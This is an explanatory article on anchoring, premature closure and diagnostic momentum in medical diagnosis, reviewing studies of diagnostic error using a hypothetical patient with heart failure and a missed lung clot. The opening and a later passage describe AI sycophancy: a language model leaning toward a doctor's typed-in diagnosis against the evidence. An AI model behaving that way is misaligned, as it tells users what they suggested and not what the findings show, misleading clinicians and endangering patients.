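# Anchoring and premature closure in medical diagnosis as a way to understand sycophancy in AI models

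## What are anchoring and premature closure, and how do doctors reach a diagnosis?

Anchoring and premature closure are reasoning errors that can lead a doctor to a wrong diagnosis or keep the doctor from correcting one. A doctor who anchors gives too much weight to early information, such as a first impression or a label in the notes, and adjusts too little to what comes later. A doctor who closes prematurely stops considering other diagnoses before adequately testing the favoured one. Either can cause a diagnostic error, meaning a diagnosis that is wrong, missed or avoidably late. The US National Academies' 2015 report *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* named both among the key contributors to such errors, according to *Clarifying the muddle*, a review of cognitive biases in medicine.

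An old remedy is a second reader, who assesses the case to check the first doctor's diagnosis. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now attempt this in seconds. But a doctor who consults one may well type in a suspected diagnosis along with the symptoms. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with a user's stated view more than the evidence warrants. If a doctor writes "probably heart failure", a sycophantic model will lean towards heart failure even when the findings suggest something else. What should a second reader correct in a doctor's reasoning, and can a sycophantic model do it?

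### From first impression to diagnosis

In the textbook order that Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020) describe in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, an emergency doctor takes a history, examines the patient, draws up a differential diagnosis (the ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings), and then orders tests to narrow the list.

In practice, doctors form hypotheses much earlier than that order suggests. Hartigan and colleagues cite interviews showing that emergency doctors formed most of their hypotheses without conscious effort, either before the first assessment or within its first five minutes. A doctor can form a hypothesis before meeting the patient by reading the old record and the triage note, a short entry that a nurse writes when the patient arrives.

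Doctors probably have to start with a few early guesses, because medicine has thousands of known diagnoses and nobody can go through them all. They use these guesses to decide what to ask and where to look. Corrao and Argano (2022), in *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning*, admit that it is unclear how doctors produce this list of guesses from memory. A doctor may list a disease because it is likely, or because missing it would be disastrous even if it is improbable.

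Each hypothesis then implies findings that the doctor can check for. Corrao and Argano give the example of a breathless patient. If the cause is heart failure, the doctor would expect a raised level of BNP, a hormone that the heart releases under strain, and a widened vena cava, the large vein that returns blood to the heart. If neither turns up, the doctor has to consider other causes, such as pneumonia. Treatment can also test the diagnosis, since a patient who doesn't improve on the right drug for the suspected condition may have a different one. All of this depends on the last stage, revision, in which the doctor reorders the list of hypotheses.

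### Fast and slow thinking

Pat Croskerry, of Dalhousie University, did much to bring the dual-process account of reasoning from psychology into medicine. It holds that people combine fast recognition (System 1) with slow, deliberate analysis (System 2). Doctors use System 1 to diagnose an illness almost at once when they recognise its pattern, and have to work it out with System 2 when they don't. Novices become skilled as enough repetition turns the slow analysis into recognition.

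*Cognitive debiasing 1* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) makes several claims about how System 1 and System 2 interact. Doctors can move back and forth between them. System 2 can override a hunch, but relying heavily on System 1 can crowd out reflection, and the brain returns to System 1 whenever it can. Psychologists' rule of thumb is that people spend about 95% of their time in System 1. Fatigue, lack of sleep and overload push doctors further towards it. Doctors seldom correct its mistakes because fast thinking happens largely outside awareness.

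This does not mean that System 1 is the faulty part. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* reports that radiologists can detect abnormalities in an image with around 70% accuracy in 200 milliseconds, much faster than careful deduction would allow. Experts use both modes. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes expertise as moving between rapid recognition and deliberate checking. Croskerry and colleagues likewise think the best reasoning blends the two, with more recognition when a patient is about to die and more reflection when the case is unusual.

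Hartigan and colleagues write that experienced doctors make more accurate fast judgments but also commit to a diagnosis earlier, which exposes them to premature closure. But they also cite a small study in which trainees were more likely to reach a quick diagnosis by explaining away whatever did not fit.

The account is a good description of two ways of thinking but a weaker explanation of any particular mistake. Croskerry and colleagues concede that a reader of a case report cannot determine which mode the doctor was using, and in 2013 they called the evidence for the role of bias in diagnostic error "still scarce". Researchers have argued about how much diagnostic error to blame on faulty thinking since at least Mark Graber's 2005 study of 100 such errors.

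### What "anchoring" meant first

The word "anchoring" comes from a 1974 article in *Science* by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among participants who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the effect. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from an initial value and adjust too little from it.

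The number on the wheel had no bearing on Africa, so any influence it had on participants' answers was a mistake. But an early diagnosis is usually evidence. A patient with a history of heart failure who becomes breathless quite often does have worsening heart failure, and a sensible doctor starts there. So a doctor is anchoring only if they give the starting point *more* weight than it deserves. To demonstrate this, a researcher has to know how much weight it deserved, which makes anchoring much harder to show in a clinic than in the wheel experiment.

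Clinicians mostly use the word without worrying about this. Corrao and Argano describe anchoring as latching on to one aspect of the first consultation and then refusing to change one's mind. Hartigan and colleagues write of doctors who "anchor on a diagnosis" because they recently saw a similar case or because the triage note suggested it. Here the anchor is just an early hypothesis, wherever it came from. Hartigan and colleagues also blur anchoring with premature closure, which they suggest preventing by looking for a second fracture on a hand X-ray rather than "anchoring on the first noted fracture".

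In anchoring, the doctor has later evidence but revises the diagnosis too little in response, whereas in premature closure the doctor stops looking too soon and never gets that evidence.

### A breathless patient

A hypothetical woman of 74 with known heart failure arrives at an emergency department short of breath. In heart failure the heart pumps too weakly, and fluid collects in the lungs and legs. But this time the cause is a pulmonary embolism, a clot, usually from a leg vein, that blocks an artery in the lung. The pairing of heart failure and pulmonary embolism is realistic enough that Dan Ly and colleagues used it in their 2023 study of triage notes in US veterans' hospitals.

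There are clues. She spent the past week in bed with a bad back, which makes clots more likely. One calf is more swollen than the other. Her chest X-ray shows no fluid on the lungs.

The nurse writes "history of heart failure, short of breath", and the doctor has a hypothesis before seeing the patient. Nothing has gone wrong yet. Then the BNP result comes back high. BNP is often high in people with chronic heart failure even when they are stable, and a clot that strains the heart can raise it too, so the result does little to separate the two diagnoses, even though it feels like confirmation of heart failure.

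Anchoring would happen when the doctor weighs the clues. The doctor attributes the swollen calf to heart failure and decides that the X-ray is clear because the fluid has not shown up yet, so the clot stays near the bottom of the differential. Premature closure would happen earlier. The doctor reads the BNP result, writes "acute heart failure", prescribes a drug to clear the fluid and moves on without looking at the patient's legs, asking about her week or ordering the CT scan that would show the clot.

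Some made-up numbers help. Suppose that only these two explanations are possible, and that on her history heart failure is nine times as likely as a clot, which puts the clot at 10%. Suppose also that the clues, taken together, are six times as likely if she has a clot as if she has heart failure. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, says to multiply the odds by that factor:

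1 : 9 in favour of a clot, times 6, gives 6 : 9, or 40%.

The anchored doctor has seen every clue but raises the estimated chance of a clot only from 10% to perhaps 15%. The doctor who closed early never collected the clues. Their estimate of 10% is fair given what they know, but they were wrong to stop looking while there was still a 10% chance of a clot.

This matters for a second reader, because the two doctors need different help. The anchored doctor has already seen the swollen calf and needs an argument about how much weight to give it. For the other doctor, the question "have you looked at her legs?" might be enough. But both doctors write the same words in the record, so the reader can't tell from it which error occurred, and one doctor can easily make both errors with the same patient.

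Croskerry and colleagues describe a real case. A 19-year-old woman was in a psychiatric hospital with depression and anxiety, and the staff attributed her bouts of rapid breathing to the anxiety. She was taking contraceptive pills, which raise the risk of clots. A doctor sent her to an emergency department to "rule out pneumonia". Her heart rate was high, the chest X-ray showed no pneumonia, and two doctors agreed that she could go back to the psychiatric hospital. She had a cardiac arrest on the pavement outside and died, and the autopsy found massive clots in her lungs. After the X-ray showed no pneumonia, nobody had looked for another cause. Croskerry and colleagues name premature closure among the biases involved.

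*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a second case, in which the team did have a warning from its own test. A patient with a history of extensive clots had stopped blood thinners in hospital while awaiting a repeat colonoscopy. Three days later, the patient developed sharp chest pain and falling oxygen. The doctors suspected pneumonia, and although the X-ray showed no sign of it, they chose to watch and wait. Later that day the patient collapsed, and a CT scan found clots in both lungs. The researchers who reviewed the chart recorded that the doctors had given too much weight to a coexisting diagnosis, which is close to anchoring in the strict sense.

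### How often diagnoses go wrong

Estimates of how often diagnoses go wrong, and how often patients suffer for it, differ enormously because researchers count in different ways, as Newman-Toker (2025) explains in *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?*

Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) made the first national estimate of serious harm from diagnostic error across US hospitals and clinics in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*. They estimate that 795,000 Americans a year die or suffer permanent disability after a missed or delayed diagnosis, with a plausible range from 598,000 to just over a million. About 371,000 of these are deaths. They counted new cases of 15 dangerous diseases, including stroke, sepsis and lung cancer, using hospital discharge data and cancer registries. They multiplied those counts by the share of cases that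 doctors miss at first and by the share in which serious harm follows, taking both mainly from earlier clinical studies. They then extended the estimate to other vascular diseases, infections and cancers, and finally to all diseases.

That estimate comes from multiplying many numbers together, and each is uncertain. Some of the error rates come from older studies or from other countries. Counting disease more conservatively lowers the total to 549,000. Newman-Toker and colleagues do not say that better diagnosis would have saved all these people, and they leave out the opposite error, in which doctors diagnose and treat a disease that the patient does not have. By their figures, a patient with one of the dangerous diseases has about an 11% risk of a missed diagnosis and a 4% risk of serious harm from it, while for someone visiting a doctor for any reason the risk of serious harm is below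 0.1%.

Clots do badly in these figures. Doctors initially miss 20.4% of clots in the veins and lungs, against 1.5% of heart attacks.

Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, reach a much lower number with a different method. They used insurance claims to study 302,837 emergency admissions for ten dangerous conditions among older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance scheme. In 4.5% of admissions, an emergency department had seen the patient and sent them home in the previous nine days. Some of those visits would have been for unrelated problems, so Lin and colleagues subtracted the rate of such visits among comparable patients, about 1.2%, which left 3.2%. The figure for pulmonary embolism was 4.0%.

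The 20% and 4% figures differ partly because the higher one also covers clots outside the lungs. More importantly, Lin's method only counts patients whom a doctor sent home and who lived to come back. It would probably miss the woman with heart failure, because her doctor would admit her with the wrong diagnosis, someone might find the clot on the third day, and the claims would show no earlier discharge. For the kind of error discussed here, 4% looks like an undercount. However, Lin and colleagues point out that a widely quoted official estimate of more than 7.4 million misdiagnosed emergency patients a year in the US rests on four small studies, all from other countries.

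The remaining method is to have doctors read the charts. In a study by Andrew Auerbach of the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues, trained clinicians reviewed nearly 2,500 records from 29 academic hospitals. They found a diagnostic error in 550 patients, or 23%, and harm in 436, as Axios reported in *Patients are hurt by diagnostic errors more often than you think* (2024). But all the patients in the study had died or been moved to intensive care, so the sample leans towards cases in which something went wrong.

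Marx and colleagues instead studied 347 ordinary patients, drawn in random order from the internal medicine wards of five Swiss hospitals. Two doctors read each chart and found a diagnostic error in 52 patients, or 15%. Harm followed in 43 of the 52, but was major in only five. A recent American study with similar methods found errors in 7% of patients. The best guess for an ordinary medical ward is probably between those two figures, but it is uncertain. Working separately, the Swiss reviewers agreed that there was an error in only 18 patients. They disagreed or were unsure about many more, and counted 32 of those cases as errors after discussion with senior colleagues. They also knew how each case had turned out, which the treating doctors could not have known at the time.

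The Swiss charts come nearest to a count of anchoring and premature closure. In 40 of the 52 cases, the reviewers recorded that the doctors had failed to consider the correct diagnosis or had considered it late. In 26, they recorded that the doctors had given too much weight to a competing or coexisting diagnosis. The first figure can't be taken as a count of premature closure, or the second as a count of anchoring, because the reviewers could record as many faults as they liked for each error and recorded nearly seven on average. Also, a doctor who never thought of a clot may have stopped looking too soon, or may not have known that a clot can present that way.

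## Do doctors misdiagnose because of biased thinking or because of missing knowledge?

The 2021 experiment *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* reports broad agreement among researchers that flaws in doctors' thinking are a major cause of diagnostic error. Researchers disagree, however, about which flaw matters most. Croskerry is the best-known advocate of the view that it is cognitive bias, a predictable slant in how people handle information. Geoff Norman, of McMaster University in Canada, puts more of the blame on gaps in knowledge and experience.

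The answer affects what a second reader should do. Asking a doctor to think again might be enough if they have the right knowledge but haven't used it, but more thinking may not help a doctor who lacks that knowledge.

### The case for bias

Doctors often miss diseases that they know well, which is probably the best reason to blame bias. Every emergency doctor learns about pulmonary embolism. The two who agreed that Croskerry's 19-year-old patient could go back to the psychiatric hospital almost certainly knew that contraceptive pills raise the risk of clots, so more teaching about clots probably wouldn't have helped.

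People who blame biased thinking most often cite Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine*, a study of 100 real diagnostic errors involving internists, the doctors who treat adults for non-surgical illness. The cases came from voluntary reports, hospital quality reviews and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. Ninety of the errors involved injury, and 33 patients died. The researchers looked for causes in the records and interviewed the doctors when they could.

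They judged that seven of the errors were nobody's fault. In the other 93 they found 548 contributing factors, almost six per error. Organisational problems (such as poor teamwork) contributed to 65% of the errors and thinking problems contributed to 74%, which means many errors had both. The most common kind of thinking problem was faulty synthesis, in which the doctor has the findings but puts them together wrongly. The most common single cause was premature closure. Lack of knowledge accounted for only about 3%, according to Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*.

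Croskerry's side also has a reason to distrust laboratory experiments that find little bias. A doctor reading a tidy written case at a desk is not tired or being interrupted. Croskerry and Campbell (2021), in *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure*, argue that experiments disturb the context in which diagnoses go wrong. They therefore worked backwards through 30 real emergency cases in which the diagnosis had failed, looking for biases, gaps in knowledge and working conditions that make mistakes likely. Their complaint about experiments is fair, but it leaves the bias side relying on people who read about a mistake afterwards and decide what caused it.

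### The case for missing knowledge

Norman accepts the dual-process account. But in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, he, Pelaccia and colleagues describe System 1 as drawing largely on experience and System 2 largely on formal knowledge, so either can fail for lack of knowledge.

The 74-year-old woman had both heart failure and a clot. A doctor who has treated hundreds of patients with heart failure, but few who also had a clot, may not think of a clot at all. Slowing down and working through the findings won't produce the right answer unless the doctor knows that BNP can be high in both conditions, because without that fact, careful reasoning leads back to heart failure. Norman also doubts that premature closure, the favourite example of those who blame bias, is a System 1 error, because it happens while the doctor is collecting and combining information.

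*Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019), a reply that defends the bias explanation, describes Norman's group as arguing that missing knowledge is the main cause of diagnostic error. But the group accepts that bias and missing knowledge probably both contribute, and thinks existing studies can't show how the two interact. It objects to the assumption that most errors come from bias and that doctors could avoid them by learning to recognise it.

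In *Missed and delayed diagnoses in the ambulatory setting* (Gandhi, Kachalia and colleagues, 2006), a different set of reviewers examined malpractice claims and found 181 diagnostic errors in outpatient care. They concluded that lack of knowledge contributed to 48% of the errors, compared with the earlier 3%, and that failures of judgment contributed to 79%. These reviewers could also name several causes per error, knew how the lawsuits had ended, and agreed only moderately on what counted as an error.

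The studies involved different patients and doctors, and the two percentages may not measure quite the same thing, but the gap between 3% and 48% probably depends a lot on what reviewers count as a lack of knowledge. Mamede and colleagues cite a case from Graber's study in which a patient had a high but stable white cell count because of myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder, and the doctor mistook it for a sign of sepsis. Graber's team classed this as giving too much weight to a finding, but a doctor may have heard of the syndrome without knowing that it can cause a high but stable count. Reviewers can see that the doctor misread the count, but they usually have no way to find out why.

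Research on experience raises a question about Norman's view, however. If experience supplies the knowledge that matters, older doctors should diagnose more accurately, but Mamede and colleagues report that studies find a slight decline in accuracy with years in practice. Perhaps the knowledge that protects doctors from error is too specific to be measured by years in practice.

### Finding bias after the fact

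Graber's reviewers knew that every diagnosis in front of them was wrong, which may have led them to see more bias than there was. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) tested this possibility. They gave 37 doctors eight written cases, each describing how a clinician had investigated a patient, and asked which biases from a list were present. The ending implied that the clinician's diagnosis was right in half the cases and wrong in the other half. The doctors were recruited from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so they were about as well prepared for the task as anyone.

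They found an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They also failed to agree on which biases were present. Agreement on individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

This seriously weakens any estimate that relies on reviewers' judgments to count how many errors bias causes. Hartigan and colleagues count nearly 40 biases described in medicine, so a reviewer who knows the outcome can usually find one that fits. In Zwaan's test, reviewers found nearly two biases per case even when the diagnosis was correct. The same problem affects Croskerry and Campbell's 30 cases, which they chose because the diagnosis had failed.

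The result doesn't show that biases are rare, though. Zwaan and colleagues used deliberately ambiguous cases, and their participants couldn't interview the clinician as Graber's team sometimes did. A bias can also affect a diagnosis without anyone being able to detect it later. *Teaching Critical Thinking* makes roughly this point in defending the bias explanation, noting that the steps of a diagnosis go by quickly and that doctors rarely write them down and may not be aware of them. Hindsight could just as easily lead a reviewer to see ignorance where there was none, which Zwaan and colleagues did not test, so the 48% is no more trustworthy than the 3%.

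### Slowing down

Experiments avoid some of this trouble because the researcher changes one thing and counts the errors. If hasty System 1 thinking causes most mistakes, then doctors who take more care should make fewer.

Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, tested whether doctors diagnose more accurately when told to take more care. They gave the same 20 cases on a computer to residents (doctors in specialist training) at three Canadian medical schools. In 2010 they asked 96 residents to be as quick as they could without making mistakes, and in 2011 they asked another 108 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group took 89 seconds per case and got 45.0% right, compared with 69 seconds and 44.5% for the quick group.

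In both groups, wrong answers took an average of 17 seconds longer than right ones. This fits poorly with the idea that speed causes errors, but it doesn't mean that slow thinking causes them, because people take longer over cases they find hard.

The trial's two groups came from different years and were not randomly assigned, and twenty extra seconds isn't much time for reflection. A doctor who slows down in the emergency department may also go back and look at the patient's legs, which is impossible with a case on a computer. The trial therefore provides little evidence about premature closure in which the doctor never collects the decisive finding. It is better evidence about doctors who already have the findings, and for them a general instruction to be careful seems to do nothing. Hartigan and colleagues describe two more trials with the same result, one of which used cases meant to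 provoke bias.

### Teaching doctors about bias

Croskerry's remedy, as Hartigan and colleagues summarise it, requires doctors to learn the common biases, notice when one is affecting them, decide to step in, and apply a strategy that works, without becoming too hesitant to decide anything. Noticing the bias seems the hardest step, because Croskerry himself says the fast thinking that goes wrong is largely outside awareness.

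In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014) modelled a 90-minute seminar on Croskerry's teaching. They taught it to 145 final-year medical students at the start of an emergency medicine placement, and gave another 46 that time for private study. The seminar covered availability bias, which means favouring a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind, and the habit of ending a search at the first abnormality, which is a form of premature closure.

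The students took a test more than three weeks later. In two cases, an X-ray or a heart tracing showed two problems, such as a broken bone in the hand and a dislocated finger joint. Of the students who had attended the seminar, 52% looked for a second problem, compared with 48% of those who had not. In two other cases, the correct diagnosis was an uncommon condition that resembled a common one, and 45% of each group identified it.

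Sherbino and colleagues also included two trick cases with only one problem. In these, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the untrained reported a second problem that didn't exist. Students in both groups were more likely to name a second problem when there was none than to search for one when there was. They seem to have been quite willing to keep looking, at least in an exam, but unable to read the images well enough for it to help. This fits the view that doctors misdiagnose because of missing knowledge.

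This result does not show that teaching about bias can't work. Sherbino and colleagues tested one short seminar, did not assign students at random, and had so few in the comparison group that they could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or larger. They also suggest that they may have taught the wrong people, because beginners mostly reason slowly and have less fast recognition to correct.

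Training against cognitive errors has worked in at least one randomised trial, led by Jenkins and cited by Hartigan and colleagues. Mental health professionals learned about these errors and how to counter them, and they then made fewer mistakes on written cases about bipolar disorder in children. The trial covered only that diagnosis, so the training may also have taught participants something about it. But a workshop for family medicine residents did not make them better at recognising their own risk of bias with real patients. There is very little research on this kind of teaching. When BestBETs, which publishes short evidence reviews for emergency doctors, searched for studies of it, only two of the 615 papers it found were relevant.

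### Planting a bias and repairing it

Experimenters can induce a bias deliberately, which avoids relying on reviewers, who can't agree on whether one was present. Sílvia Mamede, of Erasmus University in Rotterdam, has spent much of her career doing this. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (Mamede, van Gog and colleagues, 2010), 36 residents first evaluated the diagnoses given for six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases. Four of these resembled earlier cases but had a different cause, so a resident who was still thinking about the earlier disease might name it again. Finally, the residents rediagnosed those four cases using structured reflection.

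Structured reflection is more specific than an instruction to be careful. In the version Mamede used in a later trial, the doctor writes down the findings that support the first diagnosis, those that count against it, and those that would be expected if it were right but are missing. The doctor then does the same for each alternative and ranks all the diagnoses.

The scores below are out of a possible 4.

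| | Cases unlike the earlier ones | Look-alike cases | Look-alike cases after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year residents | 1.42 | 2.03 | 2.31 |
| Second-year residents | 2.19 | 1.55 | 2.03 |

The second-year residents' results fit the bias explanation. They did worse on the look-alike cases, and they gave the earlier, now wrong, diagnosis about twice as often as they did for the other cases. After reflecting, they regained most of the lost accuracy. This is good evidence that a bias can cause errors in doctors who are able to do better, because the same residents did better on the same cases a few minutes later.

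The first-year residents, who did better on the look-alikes, are harder to explain. Perhaps they had not yet built up the patterns that misled their seniors, but with only 18 residents in each year, the difference may not mean much. More interestingly, reflection raised their scores too, although they had shown no sign of the bias, so it apparently does something besides removing bias. It may simply get doctors to use more of what they know. Mamede and colleagues had no group that took an unstructured second look, so some of the gain may also come from seeing a case twice.

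Reading about a disease can be enough to produce this kind of bias. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose* (Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues, 2014), 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry about a disease. Six hours later, they diagnosed cases in what looked like an unrelated study. They scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that resembled the disease and 0.70 on cases that resembled a disease they hadn't read about.

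Reflection has practical limits as a cure. When the 2010 trial came out, Steven Pauker and John Wong, two doctors at Tufts Medical Center, objected that reflection takes time, so doctors can use it only on selected cases, and that the trial gave them no way to tell which (Reuters Health, *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors*, 2010). This is a serious objection because a biased doctor has no particular reason to feel that the current patient's case needs reflection.

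Whether reflection helps also depends on what the doctor already knows. Hartigan and colleagues describe another of Mamede's experiments, in which deliberate analysis made residents more accurate on complex cases and medical students less accurate. A student who has never learned what separates two diseases will do a poor job of listing the findings for and against each.

### Knowledge as protection

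If knowledge makes reflection work, then the right knowledge might protect a doctor from a planted bias even without an instruction to reflect. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) tested this in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, a randomised trial with 91 second-year residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals.

Each resident spent two hours on one group of diseases, either those that cause jaundice or those that cause chronic diarrhoea. They used structured reflection to compare similar diseases, picked out the discriminating findings (those strongly associated with only one of the diseases being compared) and checked their answers against experts' answers. A week later, to bias the residents, the researchers showed each of them a case of either viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice, or inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea.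 The residents then diagnosed six new cases. Three looked like hepatitis and three like inflammatory bowel disease, but all six had other causes.

Residents who had just seen a misleading case were then tested on cases that looked similar. Those who had studied the relevant group of diseases the week before scored 0.40 out of 1, while those who had studied the other group scored 0.24. Residents who had studied the relevant diseases also gave the diagnosis suggested by the misleading case half as often.

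The comparison group provides strong evidence that the protection came from knowing what separates these particular diseases. Those residents also practised structured reflection for two hours, with the same kind of feedback, but on different diseases. If the exercise had taught a general habit of careful thinking, it should have protected them too, but they still showed the bias.

Even so, the trial gives some support to the view that bias causes misdiagnosis. Every resident had studied one of two groups of diseases, so their scores on the two groups can be compared. When no misleading case had come first, residents scored 0.41 on diseases they had studied and 0.36 on diseases they hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The extra knowledge helped mainly when a misleading case had come first, so in this trial bias did cause errors, and knowledge prevented them.

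Residents also scored less than half the available marks when nobody had misled them and they had just studied the diseases. Mamede and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, so we can't infer from this how often doctors make mistakes in ordinary practice. But the result illustrates that many wrong answers can be explained without bias.

The second trial from 2020, by Mamede and colleagues in Rotterdam, measured what doctors already knew. The researchers planted a bias in 62 residents and gave them eight cases. They then named a disease on a screen and showed 24 findings one at a time, giving the residents at most two seconds to decide whether each finding belonged to the disease. Finally, they split the residents in half by how well they had done on the findings that help tell similar diseases apart.

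On four look-alike cases, doctors in the less knowledgeable half gave the planted diagnosis 0.97 times on average, compared with 0.35 times for those in the more knowledgeable half. The halves hardly differed when no bias had been planted. They had about the same number of years in practice, reported similar experience with the diseases and spent almost the same time on each case. Doctors with equal time in practice can differ in how well they know what distinguishes one disease from another, which may explain why years of work are such a poor guide to accuracy.

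Both halves of the group took a few seconds longer on the look-alike cases, as if something bothered them, but only those who knew the findings that distinguish the diagnoses seem to have benefited from the extra time.

This trial is weaker evidence than the Brazilian one. It did not assign knowledge at random, so the residents who did well on the test may have differed in other ways too. The planted bias also had no significant effect on the residents as a whole, and even in the less knowledgeable half the effect could have been due to chance.

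More importantly, none of these experiments closely reproduces the errors at issue here. Mamede induced availability bias, which helps explain how a wrong diagnosis gets to the top of a doctor's list, while anchoring and premature closure explain why it stays there. Her residents received each case complete, so she could not observe a doctor underreacting to a late test result or failing to order the test. Studies of real emergency visits come closer to capturing these errors. Mamede and colleagues say they don't know whether knowledge would protect doctors from other biases, or whether experienced doctors would benefit as much as residents did.

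*Augmentation or erosion* concludes that biases and gaps in knowledge contribute about equally to diagnostic failure, but the evidence doesn't support such a precise comparison. The trials better support the looser claim that the two often work together. An early wrong idea does the most harm when the doctor has a weak grasp of the findings that would rule it out.

### What each view asks of a second reader

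Suppose the doctor treating the 74-year-old woman asks for a second reading. If the problem is bias, it might be enough for the second reader to ask what else this could be and what doesn't fit. If the problem is missing knowledge, the reader has to suggest pulmonary embolism and point out the findings that separate it from heart failure. These are the clear X-ray, the single swollen calf and the week in bed, but not the high BNP.

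Giving doctors the findings that distinguish one diagnosis from another seems more likely to help than prompting them to reconsider. Telling doctors to be careful has had no measurable effect, and Hartigan and colleagues report that a tool for catching biases in reading electrocardiograms did not reduce errors overall. Structured prompts can help, but mostly doctors who already know enough to answer them. Asking "what else could this be?" does very little for a doctor who has no other diagnosis in mind, whereas the distinguishing findings take only a few seconds to read, even for a doctor who knew all about clots and was merely hasty.

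*Augmentation or erosion* takes a similar view of AI. It expects a system to help most if it gives doctors the relevant knowledge and helps them distinguish between competing diagnoses without adding to their mental load, though as of October 2026 it had found no study that tested this directly. In the Brazilian trial, studying jaundice did not protect participants from mistakes about diarrhoea, which suggests that a second reader has to bring up the right alternative. If the patient does not have heart failure, a second reader that elaborates on it because the doctor typed it in would be supplying knowledge about the wrong disease.

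## How does a diagnosis written down by one clinician steer the next?

Mamede's residents got their wrong ideas from cases they had just read, but a hospital doctor can also get one from a colleague's notes. Diagnostic momentum occurs when a tentative diagnosis comes to seem more certain as it passes from one clinician or record to the next. In Croskerry's definition, as it appears in Relias Media's *A Catalogue of Cognitive Dispositions to Respond*, labels grow "stickier and stickier" as patients, paramedics, nurses and doctors pass them on, until a possibility has become a certainty.

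### How a guess hardens

The triage note on the 74-year-old woman was accurate. Suppose the emergency doctor then writes "probably acute heart failure" as a guess and sends her to a ward. The admission form asks for a diagnosis. In *Patients do not always arrive with diagnoses*, the physician Robert Centor (2014) complained that American emergency doctors have to supply one, and that rules like this increase anchoring. Centor was reporting conversations with other doctors and had no data, but a form with space for only one diagnosis leaves no room to add that she might have a clot and that nobody has looked at her legs.

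The night doctor copies the line into the ward notes and may well drop the "probably". Doctors and nurses write a lot of the record by copying. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed 104 million clinical notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier notes. About half of the duplicated text came from notes written by someone else. These figures show how easily a label can spread, but the study didn't measure how often the copied text was wrong.

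By morning, three notes mention acute heart failure, and a senior doctor who reads them may feel that three colleagues agree, even though two of the notes copied the diagnosis from the first. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that heart failure started out nine times as likely as a clot, and that one doctor's considered opinion in favour of heart failure triples those odds to 27 to 1. The chance of a clot is then 3.6%. If the reader counts the copies as two more opinions, the odds triple twice more, to 243 to 1, and the chance of a clot seems to fall to 0.4%, although the copies add no new information about the patient.

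Under American billing rules, a diagnosis code can leave out the doctor's doubt. RACmonitor's *Don't be Uncertain about Uncertain Diagnoses* quotes the national coding guidelines, which require hospitals to code a diagnosis that is "probable" or "suspected" at discharge as if it were confirmed. The rule covers only hospital billing for inpatients, but a doctor who later sees just the code cannot tell that the diagnosis was uncertain.

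*Functional Neurological Symptom Disorder Obscured by Incomplete Diagnostic Communication*, a 2026 case report, describes a patient whose record carried a tentative label of autoimmune plexopathy, an inflammation of a network of nerves. The patient had a functional disorder, in which the symptoms are real but do not come from nerve damage. Doctors kept treating the suspected inflammation, at one point with high-dose steroids. Case reports can't show how common this is, because doctors write up cases in which the label turned out to be wrong.

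### Heart failure in the triage note

Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, looked for the effect of a diagnostic label in ordinary practice. They studied 108,019 visits to US veterans' emergency departments between 2011 and 2018 by patients who already had a diagnosis of heart failure and came in short of breath. The triage note, a field called "patient visit reason", mentioned heart failure in 4,392 visits (4.1%), for example as "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath/congestive heart failure).

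Since all the patients had heart failure, the label only made a known diagnosis more prominent. Ly and colleagues left out patients taking blood thinners, because they are much less likely to develop a new clot. They compared visits to the same doctor, so that a few unusually cautious doctors couldn't distort the result, and adjusted for heart failure severity and several risk factors for clots.

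| | Heart failure in visit reason | No heart failure in visit reason |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time from arrival to that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Doctor ordered a BNP test | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Doctors tested about a third fewer of the labelled patients for a clot, and more of them for heart failure. The delay is the least certain of these figures, because before adjustment it was only eight minutes and could have been due to chance.

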